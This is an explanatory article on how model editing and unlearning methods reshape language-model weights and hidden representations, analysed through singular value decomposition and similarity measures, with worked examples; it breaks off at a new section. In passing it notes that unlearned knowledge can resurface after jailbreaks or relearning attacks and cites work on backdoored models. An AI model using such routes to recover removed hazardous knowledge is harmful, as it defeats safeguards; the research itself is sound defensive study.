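# How editing and unlearning change the internal geometry of language models, as measured by singular value decomposition

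## What editing, unlearning and singular value decomposition are

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are matrices of numbers set during training. Editing and unlearning methods change these weights after training, without retraining the model from scratch. Editing is meant to change the model's answers about chosen facts while leaving its other behavior the same. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, such as private records or the text of a copyrighted book. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into directions and strengths, and researchers use it to describe what editing or unlearning did inside the model.

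Researchers take these measurements because they cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether an intervention replaced, removed or only hid a piece of knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that supposedly removed information often comes back after a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards) or a little further training. The measurements can also show what else the intervention disturbed.

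### Hidden representations and feed-forward layers

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's hidden representation. Many papers call it an activation or a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was often used in early editing research, has 48 layers, and each hidden representation consists of 1,600 numbers.

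A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. If hˡ is the hidden representation after layer l, then

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mˡ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The hidden representation at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. One consequence matters for every measurement on representations: a change to one layer's weights alters the hidden representations of all later layers too, although the weights of those layers have not moved.

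The feed-forward network has two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W σ(W_in x)

Here x is the token's hidden representation after normalisation. W_in widens it, typically by a factor of four (to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and W, the down-projection matrix, brings it back to its original width. Most of the editing literature is about W, but its name varies between papers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) calls it W_proj, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls it W_out, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) calls it W_down.

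The choice of this matrix goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who described the feed-forward network in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* as a memory with thousands of cells. Each row of W_in is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of W is a value, which the network adds to its output in proportion to the response. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of text that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text that ends in a range of times. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word for a value matched the actual next word of the text that most strongly triggered its key at most about 3.5% of the time. That is low, though far above chance (0.0004%), and in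 the lower layers the match was close to zero.

Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, and that the layer's top prediction differed from every cell's top prediction in at least 68% of cases. A single cell therefore seems a poor unit for storing a fact. Editing methods instead treat the whole matrix W as one linear memory. From here on, "key" means the entire vector k that enters W for some token, and the value is the vector v = Wk that comes out.

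To choose a token and a layer for their edits, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single hidden representations to their clean values. Restoring the one at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They therefore edit a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model, using a key taken from the subject's last token.

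### Editing as a rank-one change

Suppose the model places the Space Needle in Seattle and an editor wants it to answer Paris. Let k be the key for "Space Needle", and v* an output vector that would lead the later layers to produce "Paris". The weight update ΔW then has to satisfy

(W + ΔW)k = v*, or ΔW k = v* − Wk

The right-hand side is the residual, the gap between the output wanted and the output the matrix gives now. In GPT-2 XL this is 1,600 equations for about ten million unknown entries, so there are endless solutions. The natural choice is the smallest one, counting size as the sum of squared entries. Take it row by row. Row i of ΔW must have an inner product with k equal to the i-th number of the residual, and the shortest vector with a given inner product with k is one that points along k. Stacking the rows gives the basic rank-one edit:

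ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the denominator and leaves the residual, as required. ΔW has rank one, which means that for any input it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the residual times (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk). The edit therefore adds part of the new fact to the output for every key that isn't at right angles to k, whether or not it should.

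Real keys overlap a good deal, which is why ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, adds a correction. Collect the keys whose outputs should stay put as the columns of a matrix K. In place of the smallest ΔW, ROME looks for the one that disturbs those outputs least, that is, the one that minimises ‖ΔW K‖² while still meeting the requirement for k. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔW KKᵀ = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ. With C = KKᵀ, solving for Λ leads to

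ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C is the identity matrix, this reduces to the basic formula. Otherwise, C⁻¹ gives less weight to the parts of k that the preserved keys use heavily and more weight to the parts they rarely use, so the edit responds to what is distinctive about the Space Needle. The drawback is that the update is usually larger than the basic one, and never smaller. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of the keys that mattered in pre-training.

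ROME computes k and v* before applying the formula. It gets k by averaging over texts in which the subject's name follows one of 50 short random passages. It finds v* by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and raising the probability of the new answer. A penalty makes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is stay close to the old ones. The result of this search affects how far the edit moves W and towards which output.

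MEMIT, from Meng and colleagues' second paper, extends this to thousands of facts. It gives up the demand that every new fact fit exactly and asks for the best compromise, in the least-squares sense, between the new facts and the old ones. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and their residuals as columns of R,

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text times a weight λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count. The rank of this update can be as high as the number of facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) layers 3 to 8. It first works out what the hidden representation at layer 8 should be. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, with the keys computed afresh after each step. On 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the edited model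 gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, and 21.0% when ROME inserted the facts one after another.

That gap makes the two methods look more different than they are. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that both preserve old keys and memorise new ones under the same objective, ROME with an exact constraint and MEMIT with a least-squares one. When both edited a single fact in a single layer of GPT-J, using a more stable implementation of ROME, their overall scores were identical at 92.34. A comparison of their geometry should therefore use the same number of layers and facts for both, or it will mostly measure how MEMIT spreads its changes.

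ROME and MEMIT are no longer the state of the art, but later editors build on them. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose one of these, AlphaEdit, for their experiments in *KnowledgeSmith* because it had outperformed both. AlphaEdit projects each update away from the preserved keys.

### Three ways to unlearn

An editor has a v* to aim for. Unlearning has no such target, only a standard of comparison: the model one would have got by training without the unwanted data. The data whose influence is to go form the forget set, and the data on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. Since retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, most methods fine-tune the existing one on a loss with two parts,

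L = L_forget + γ L_retain

where γ sets the balance. L_retain is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, or a penalty for departing from the original model there. Luo and colleagues point out that editing fits the same scheme. It pulls the model's answers towards a distribution that contains the new fact, and unlearning pulls them towards a neutral one. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

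Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, introduced it for removing particular token sequences from language models. Where training lowers the prediction loss, gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = E[log π(y|x)]

over the forget set, π(y|x) being the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x. On models of up to 2.7 billion parameters they could bring a sequence to the point where it was no easier to extract than text the model had never seen, and the larger models lost little general ability. Trying to forget many sequences at once did cause serious damage, though.

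The damage occurs because a log-probability has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely, and its gradient does not fade once the model has stopped predicting the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent without a retain loss on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors. Forgetting quality improved briefly, but then both it and the model's general usefulness dropped and the output turned to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

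Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its own earlier state. If ρ is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) between the current probability of a forget-set text and its probability under the original model, then

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + ρ^β)]

This loss has the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). At the start of training, ρ and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, once the probability of the text has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the text has little further effect on training. As β goes to zero, the multiplier stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results on TOFU when the forget set made up half of the data, while earlier methods struggled even with a tenth.

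Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the model's output alone and acts on hidden representations at one chosen layer. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives, the losses are

L_forget = E‖h − cu‖², L_retain = E‖h − h_ref‖²

The first runs over tokens of the forget set and the second over tokens of the retain set. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length one, c sets how far the target lies from the origin, and h_ref is the hidden representation in the original model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. An early version, called CUT, pushed representations along the difference between the model's representations of "You are a novice at" a topic and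 "You are an expert at" it, instead of toward a random target. On a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 1.5 points.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that a push in a random direction works because it lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so that the answers come out wrong or senseless. This would explain the disrupted output, but it does not by itself imply that the knowledge has gone from the weights. The paper also finds that RMU is less effective at middle and later layers, and proposes Adaptive RMU, which scales the length of the target with the length of the original representation.

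Gradient ascent and NPO specify only what the model should output, leaving open which internal directions move. RMU specifies the internal change directly by training the model to map every forget-set token to the same point cu at a chosen layer. If the training succeeded completely, the differences between those tokens would vanish at that layer. A collapse of forget-set representations after RMU is therefore the intended result of training, and it would be a mistake to report it as a discovery about knowledge.

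Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU remain common baselines. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes gradient ascent as one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares new methods with NPO and RMU.

### Singular value decomposition

Feed a matrix W every vector of length one. The inputs form a sphere, and the outputs form an ellipsoid, a sphere that W has stretched along some axes and squashed along others. SVD is a description of that ellipsoid. It writes

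W = UΣVᵀ

where the columns u₁, u₂, … of U point along the axes of the ellipsoid, the columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the inputs that land on those axes, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the lengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. These are the singular vectors, and the σ's are the singular values. Read from right to left, the formula is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along fixed axes, then another rotation.

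The same equation can be written as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and the blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* recommends this as the most natural way to think about it. Each term is a rank-one map. It takes the part of the input that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and sends it out along uᵢ. Keeping only the first few terms gives the best possible approximation of W by a matrix of that rank, and for this reason researchers often look first at the dominant subspace of the weights, the span of the singular vectors with the largest singular values.

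The basic rank-one edit is already in this form. Its ΔW has a single non-zero singular value, the length of the residual divided by the length of k. Its output direction is that of the residual, and its input direction is that of k, or of C⁻¹k with ROME's correction. Adding ΔW to W can change every term in W's decomposition. In a two-dimensional example, suppose W stretches the first axis by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so that its singular values are 2 and 1, and the key k lies along the second axis.

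| New value v* for k = (0, 1) | Singular values after the edit | Turn of the leading input direction | Turn of the leading output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5) | 2 and 1.5 | 0° | 0° |
| (1, 1) | 2.29 and 0.87 | 31.7° | 13.3° |

An edit with v* = (0, 1.5) strengthens an existing direction and changes only the singular values, which is rescaling. An edit with v* = (1, 1) links the key to an output direction that previously belonged to a different input. This also turns the singular vectors, which is rotation. Both are rank-one edits of a single key, made with the formula above.

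SVD applies just as well to a table of data. Run a model on a set of texts, take the hidden representations of N tokens at one layer, each with d numbers, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H. Subtract the average row from every row to get the centred matrix H̃, and decompose it as H̃ = UΣVᵀ. The covariance matrix of the representations, which records how their coordinates vary together, is then

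H̃ᵀH̃/N = V(Σ²/N)Vᵀ

because UᵀU is the identity and drops out. The columns of V are therefore the directions of greatest variance, and σᵢ²/N is the variance along the i-th of them. These directions are the principal components, and finding them is principal component analysis. It is the SVD of centred representations under another name. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did this for the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the first few components carried the overwhelming majority of the variance. A long tail of minor components shared the small remainder.

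Centring is easy to forget and can change the result. If all the vectors sit far from the origin in roughly one direction, the SVD of the uncentred H mostly captures that direction, which is close to the average and reveals little about how tokens differ. RMU is designed to move the average of the forget set, so analyses with and without centring can give quite different results for the same model.

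### Weights and representations answer different questions

The SVD of a weight matrix describes what a layer can do to any input, regardless of which inputs occur, while the SVD of representations describes what the model does on a chosen set of texts. For the down-projection matrix W, if the centred keys on those texts have covariance S, the outputs have covariance WSWᵀ. The principal components of the outputs therefore depend on both S and W, so the same weights can give different components on different texts.

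A researcher can therefore find a change in a layer's weights and almost none in its outputs, or the reverse. ROME's edit for the Space Needle alters the singular values or singular vectors of W, but it hardly changes that layer's outputs on texts whose keys barely overlap with C⁻¹k. If unlearning changes only an early layer, the down-projection matrix ten layers further up keeps exactly the same singular vectors, but it receives different keys from the forget set and so produces different representations.

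## Measuring rotation and rescaling

To measure how editing or unlearning changed a model, a researcher chooses a matrix, layers, and prompts, then compares the matrix's singular value decomposition before and after the intervention. Each choice can change the result, so a claim that a method "rotates" or "shrinks" something means little without those details.

### Choosing the matrix

| What to decompose | Question it answers |
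|---|---|
| W before and W′ after | Does the layer as a whole now have different directions or strengths? |
| The weight update ΔW = W′ − W | What did the intervention add, and along which directions? |
| Representations H before and H′ after, on the same prompts | Does the model now arrange these texts differently? |
| The difference H′ − H | Along which directions did the representations move? |

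*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares the attention and feed-forward matrices of models before instruction tuning (W) and after it (W′). Luo and colleagues also compare W with W′, to contrast editing with unlearning. This comparison is easy to interpret, but a small update can be hard to detect when W is large.

The SVD of the weight change ΔW describes the update alone. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for example, uses the leading right singular vectors of ΔW to define the subspace in which fine-tuning acted. The rank of ΔW depends more on the editing method than on the knowledge being changed. A single ROME edit has rank one by construction, while fine-tuning all the weights usually gives an update of much higher rank. The SVD of ΔW also doesn't show how the update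 relates to the original weights. An edit that strengthens an existing direction can have the same singular values as one that links a key to a new output.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, deal with this by writing the update in the singular vectors of the old matrix:

P = UᵀΔWV

The entry in row i and column j of P is the amount that the update sends from the old input direction vⱼ to the old output direction uᵢ. Diagonal entries strengthen or weaken existing links, and off-diagonal entries connect an input direction to an output direction that W paired with a different input direction. A third part, ΔW − UPVᵀ, lies outside the directions that W used. It is zero for a square W but can be large for a rectangular one. The down-projection matrix of GPT-2 XL maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output, and an edit can start to use them.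 The squared sizes of the three parts add up to ‖ΔW‖², so dividing each by ‖ΔW‖² gives that part's share of the update. Updates to the same original model are measured with the same U and V, so they are directly comparable.

This decomposition can be used to test whether a measured change affects performance. Qi and colleagues added back only some parts of the update and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the score, leaving out the diagonal part kept the model within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The score fell by 20.3 points in the remaining stage, where a small model was trained on the output of a much larger one. These were ordinary post-training runs, so the result doesn't apply to editing or unlearning, but the same test would work for both.

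Comparing representations requires both models to process the same fixed texts, so that matching rows of H and H′ belong to the same token. If each model generates its own continuation, the rows no longer correspond. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes the difference between the two tables, centres it and decomposes it, keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the variance, with a maximum of 50. Centring removes the average shift, so a researcher should record it separately.

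### Choosing layers and prompts

A comparison of weights starts with the layers that the method changed, since ΔW is zero everywhere else. A comparison of representations covers the first changed layer and every layer after it. The layer just before the first changed one is a useful control, because its representations should be identical in both models. If they differ, the measurement is wrong.

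The interpretation of a change in representations depends on the prompts used to measure it. Texts from the forget set show whether representations of the target knowledge changed, texts from the retain set show whether those of nearby knowledge changed too, and unrelated texts show general damage. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used all three. A large change measured only on the forget set is ambiguous, because it would also appear if unlearning had broken the whole model.

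The unlearned model can be compared with the original model or with one retrained without the forget set. In *POUR*, a study of image classifiers, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons separately for forget and retain data. Comparing with the original model shows how far the representations have moved, while comparing with the retrained model shows whether they have moved to where they should be. The second comparison is more useful when a retrained model exists.

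The number of prompts also sets a limit. After centring, N token vectors can vary in at most N − 1 directions, so 100 prompts with one vector each give at most 99 principal components, even if each vector has 1,600 dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a stricter limit for similarity scores that don't change under any invertible linear transformation. When there are no more examples than dimensions, such a score is the same for any two full-rank representations.

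### An edit worked by hand

A two-dimensional edit is small enough to calculate in full, and it gives every measure on weights something to be tried on. Let W = diag(3, 1), which stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the second as it is. Its singular vectors are the axes themselves. The key is k = (0, 1), for which W gives the output (0, 1), and the editor wants (1, 1) instead. The residual is (1, 0), and the basic rank-one formula gives

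ΔW = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], W′ = [[3, 1], [0, 1]]

with each matrix written row by row. The new singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

W′ᵀW′ = [[9, 3], [3, 2]]

This matrix has trace 11 and determinant 9, so its eigenvalues solve x² − 11x + 9 = 0. They are 10.11 and 0.89, and the singular values are about 3.18 and 0.94.

The leading input direction is the leading eigenvector of the same matrix. For a symmetric matrix [[p, q], [q, r]] with p greater than r, that eigenvector makes an angle θ with the first axis, where tan 2θ = 2q/(p − r). Here tan 2θ = 6/7, so the input directions have turned by about 20.3°. For the output directions, the same formula applied to W′W′ᵀ = [[10, 1], [1, 1]] gives tan 2θ = 2/9, a turn of about 6.3°. The edit has also rescaled both singular values slightly.

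### Measures on weights

The simplest measure of rescaling is the ratio of each new singular value to the old one of the same rank, σᵢ′/σᵢ. In the example the ratios are 1.06 and 0.94. The rescaling is uniform if all the ratios are equal and anisotropic otherwise. He and Cao plot these ratios for every layer and find that they are stable except for the smallest singular values, where a tiny absolute change can greatly alter the ratio. Ratios cannot detect rotation, because a matrix can keep all its singular values and still map every nonzero input to a different output.

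Ratios can also disagree with the diagonal of P. In the example, U and V are both the identity, so P equals ΔW. The diagonal of P is zero, which by that measure makes the edit all rotation and no rescaling, although the singular values have moved by about 6%. Both results are correct, because in a small update a diagonal entry changes its singular value in proportion to the entry's size, while an off-diagonal entry changes singular values only in proportion to its square. A tenfold smaller edit, with v* = (0.1, 1), turns the input directions by 2.1°, about a tenth as much, and changes the singular values by only 0.06%, about a hundredth as much. An update can therefore look like nearly pure rotation just because it is small.

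For rank-one updates of any size there is an exact equation, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use to study fine-tuning. Write the update as θabᵀ, where a and b have length one and θ is its strength. If W is square, each singular value λ of the new matrix that was not already one of the old ones satisfies

(X − 1/θ)² = AB

where

A = Σ (a·uᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

B = Σ (b·vᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

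X = Σ (a·uᵢ)(b·vᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

In the example, θ = 1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so X is zero and the equation becomes (λ² − 9)(λ² − 1) = λ². This simplifies to λ⁴ − 11λ² + 9 = 0, the same equation as before with x = λ². The edit's effect on the singular values depends not only on its size but also on how its two directions overlap with all the old singular vectors.

The most detailed measure of rotation is the overlap matrix, |UᵀU′| for the output side and |VᵀV′| for the input side. Its entries are the absolute values of the cosines between each old singular vector and each new one. He and Cao take absolute values because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since flipping both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves W the same. If the directions don't change, the overlap matrix is the identity. In the example, the output-side matrix has diagonal entries of 0.994 and off-diagonal entries of 0.109, and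 the input-side matrix has 0.938 and 0.347.

The pattern away from the diagonal shows whether directions have changed rank. Suppose an update adds a strong new direction that becomes the third largest. Every old direction from the third onwards moves down one place, and the bright diagonal shifts with it. Comparing each old vector only with the new vector of the same rank would suggest that all of these directions had turned, when most had only changed places. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern after low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training only a low-rank update. The paper calls a new singular vector an intruder dimension if its cosine with every old singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can still lie within the span of the old ones. For example, a vector made of equal parts of 1,600 orthogonal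 directions lies within their span but has a cosine of only 0.025 with each.

Xie and Alanwar used the original singular values to predict how strong a LoRA update must be before an intruder appears. Over 9,840 scans of individual layers, the prediction was within a factor of two in 82% of cases, but giving every layer the median threshold of its own fine-tuning run did equally well. Better evidence for the predictions is that, given one layer with an intruder and one without, they ranked the two correctly 89% of the time on average.

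Overlap matrices use absolute values, so they don't show sign changes. Replacing W with −W reverses every output, but the singular values stay the same and both overlap matrices are still the identity. The change does appear in P, whose diagonal entries are −2σᵢ, which is one reason to compute P as well. Individual singular vectors can also be unstable when their singular values are close together, so it is useful to compare whole subspaces.

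Principal angles measure how far a subspace has rotated. Let the columns of A and B be the first k singular vectors of a matrix before and after editing or unlearning. The singular values of AᵀB are then the cosines of k angles between 0° and 90°. An angle near 0° means that the two subspaces nearly share a direction, and one near 90° means that a direction in one subspace is almost absent from the other. The angles stay the same under any change of basis within either subspace, so they cannot show whether singular vectors have rotated or changed places within it. They also don't measure changes in the singular values of the edited matrix.

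The result depends on k. In the example, k = 1 gives an angle of 20.3° on the input side, but k = 2 gives two angles of exactly zero because both subspaces are then the whole plane. In any number of dimensions, the angles are all zero when the vectors kept span the whole space. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes keeping all singular vectors of each matrix when measuring rotation with principal angles. Taken literally, this would give zero for every square matrix, regardless of training, and for a rectangular matrix on the side where the singular vectors span the space. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only the leading vectors, and reports the mean angle by layer and by the number of vectors kept.

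If one of 32 directions has turned by 90° and the others have not moved, the mean angle is only 2.8°, so a mean can hide a lost direction. Averaging over the input and output sides of a matrix hides any difference between them. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, averages the overlap of the input and output subspaces because fine-tuning can rotate one and preserve the other. For an edit, it seems better to report the two separately, since the key is on the input side and the new answer is on the output side. In the example, one side turns three times as far as the other. He and Cao found the two overlap matrices nearly identical after instruction tuning, so a large difference between the sides may help to tell an edit from that kind of training.

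Some studies want a single number that covers directions and strengths together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, keep only the leading terms of each SVD, which gives low-rank reconstructions Ŵ and Ŵ′. They then treat each as one long vector and take the cosine:

⟨Ŵ, Ŵ′⟩ / (‖Ŵ‖ ‖Ŵ′‖)

With one term kept, this score is the cosine of the input turn times the cosine of the output turn, which is 0.938 × 0.994 = 0.932 in the example. An input turn of 21.2° with no output turn would give the same score, so we cannot tell from the score which side turned. With several terms kept, anisotropic rescaling also lowers the score, but uniform rescaling never does. The number of terms kept also needs to be stated. Zhang and colleagues choose it by the terms' share of the sum of the singular values, while other studies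 use their share of the sum of the squared singular values. For W = diag(3, 1), the first direction accounts for 75% of the total by the first rule and 90% by the second.

The condition number and the effective rank describe only the singular values. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, and in the example it rises from 3 to 3.37. It reflects extreme stretching or squashing, but not rotation, uniform rescaling or changes to the singular values in between. It also jumps when a singular value reaches zero. If the second singular value of diag(3, 1) shrinks to 0.001, the condition number is 3,000, but if it shrinks to exactly zero, it is excluded and the condition number is 1. In practice, rounding errors leave small values where zeros should be, so the result depends on the cutoff below which a singular value counts as zero.

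Effective rank estimates how many directions share the work. One common definition turns the singular values into shares pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is n when all n singular values are equal, and close to 1 when one dominates. In the example, it falls from 1.75 to 1.71. Some researchers use squared singular values instead, which gives 1.38 for the original matrix, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Like the condition number, effective rank is unchanged by rotation and uniform rescaling. When Shuttleworth and colleagues computed it for fine-tuning updates, it did not account for the differences in behavior between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

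### Measures on representations

Principal angles and variance ratios can also be computed for representations, with principal components in place of singular vectors. Xu and colleagues use a simple version, the cosine between the first principal components before and after unlearning. They also measure how far the average representation moves in the plane of the original model's first two components, which detects a shift shared by all tokens. Both measures cover only one or two directions per layer, so they could miss changes in many others.

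Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes all directions into account. Let X and Y be the centred tables of representations before and after, with one token per row. The linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues use for most of their experiments, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two tables have the same pattern of inner products between tokens, up to a common factor. That pattern survives any rotation. If Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and CKA is exactly 1. CKA is therefore blind to a pure rotation of the whole space, however large.

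Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because that choice is arbitrary in networks trained from different random starting points. Le and colleagues chose CKA for the same property, which matters when comparing with a retrained model. In an edited model, however, the later layers still depend on the original axes. If the edit rotates the space without adjusting those layers, they receive different inputs, so behavior can change seriously even when CKA is 1. Xu and colleagues interpret values near 1 as nearly identical subspaces, which the score can't establish, although their check on the first principal component would detect some of the rotations that CKA misses.

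CKA also gives little weight to low-variance components. Suppose four tokens have representations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and unlearning sets the second coordinate to zero. The last two tokens become indistinguishable, but the CKA between the representations before and after unlearning is still 0.994. It stays high because CKA depends on the square of each component's variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows this, and also shows that a score related to Procrustes alignment depends on the variance itself. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), adding small random noise outside the directions that carry 90% of the variance left CKA above 0.999.

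Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation (or reflection) R that brings the two tables as close together as possible, by minimising ‖Y − XR‖². Expanding the square shows that this is the same as maximising the trace of RᵀXᵀY. If XᵀY has the SVD MSNᵀ, the trace is largest when R = MNᵀ, and the squared distance that remains is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ sᵢ

where the sᵢ are the singular values in S. The remaining distance ignores rotation just as CKA does, but the method also supplies R, which describes the rotation it removed. It therefore helps to report the distance both before and after alignment. If it is large before and close to zero after, the change was a rotation. If alignment barely reduces it, something else happened. Dividing each table by its own size first, a common step, makes the measure ignore uniform rescaling as well.

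Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared CKA and Procrustes distance on BERT, an older language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between two copies trained from different random starting points. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted sentiment from the representations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance was more sensitive, crossing the threshold with about 85% of the components deleted, but accuracy had already fallen to 70%.

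The knowledge in a forget set may occupy directions with little variance, so a high CKA on that set is weak evidence that unlearning has left those directions unchanged.

### The same deletion as shrinkage and as rotation

Even with suitable measures, the labels "shrinkage" and "rotation" may describe the position of a key more than the method that acted on it. The simplest deletion makes W return zero for a key k of length one:

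W′ = W(I − kkᵀ)

This is the basic rank-one edit with v* = 0. The matrix in brackets removes the part of any input that lies along k and leaves the rest unchanged. Le and colleagues use the same kind of projection on the features of an image classifier to delete a class.

As a first example, deleting k = (0, 1) from the earlier matrix W = diag(3, 1) gives diag(3, 0). This is pure shrinkage, because the second singular value drops from 1 to 0 while the first singular value and its directions stay the same.

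Now delete k = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the axes. The result is

W′ = [[1.5, −1.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

Both rows are multiples of (1, −1), so the only input direction left is (1, −1)/√2, which is 45° from the old leading one. W sends it to (3, −1)/√2. The length of that vector, √5 or about 2.24, is the only nonzero singular value, and its direction is about 18.4° from the old leading output direction. The same operation as before now looks like a large rotation with some shrinkage.

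| Measure, starting from diag(3, 1) | Edit: k = (0, 1), v* = (1, 1) | Deletion: k = (0, 1) | Deletion: k = (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3.18 and 0.94 | 3 and 0 | 2.24 and 0 |
| Turn of leading input direction | 20.3° | 0° | 45° |
| Turn of leading output direction | 6.3° | 0° | 18.4° |
| Share of ‖ΔW‖² on the diagonal of P | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Cosine of rank-one reconstructions | 0.93 | 1 | 0.67 |
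| Condition number (3 before) | 3.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank (1.75 before) | 1.71 | 1 | 1 |

If k lies between the two axes, at an angle φ to the second, the input direction turns by φ and the output direction by the angle whose tangent is (tan φ)/3. At φ = 10°, the output direction turns by 3.4° and the surviving singular value is 2.96. If k lies along the first axis, the result is diag(0, 1), and comparing directions by rank gives a turn of 90° on both sides. This is because the old second direction has become the first, as the overlap matrix would show, although no direction has moved.

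A deletion therefore appears as pure shrinkage only when its key lies along a singular vector of W. Editing and unlearning methods don't choose their targets in a way that makes this likely, and the keys for two facts can align differently with the singular vectors of the same layer. Before attributing a difference in rotation to the choice of method, a researcher should apply both methods to the same facts in the same layer and report Vᵀk, the overlap of each key with the old input directions.

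## Checking that a measured rotation means something

Singular vectors can rotate by a large angle even when the matrix has barely changed. Before interpreting a rotation, a researcher needs to know how much rotation an arbitrary update of the same size would have caused.

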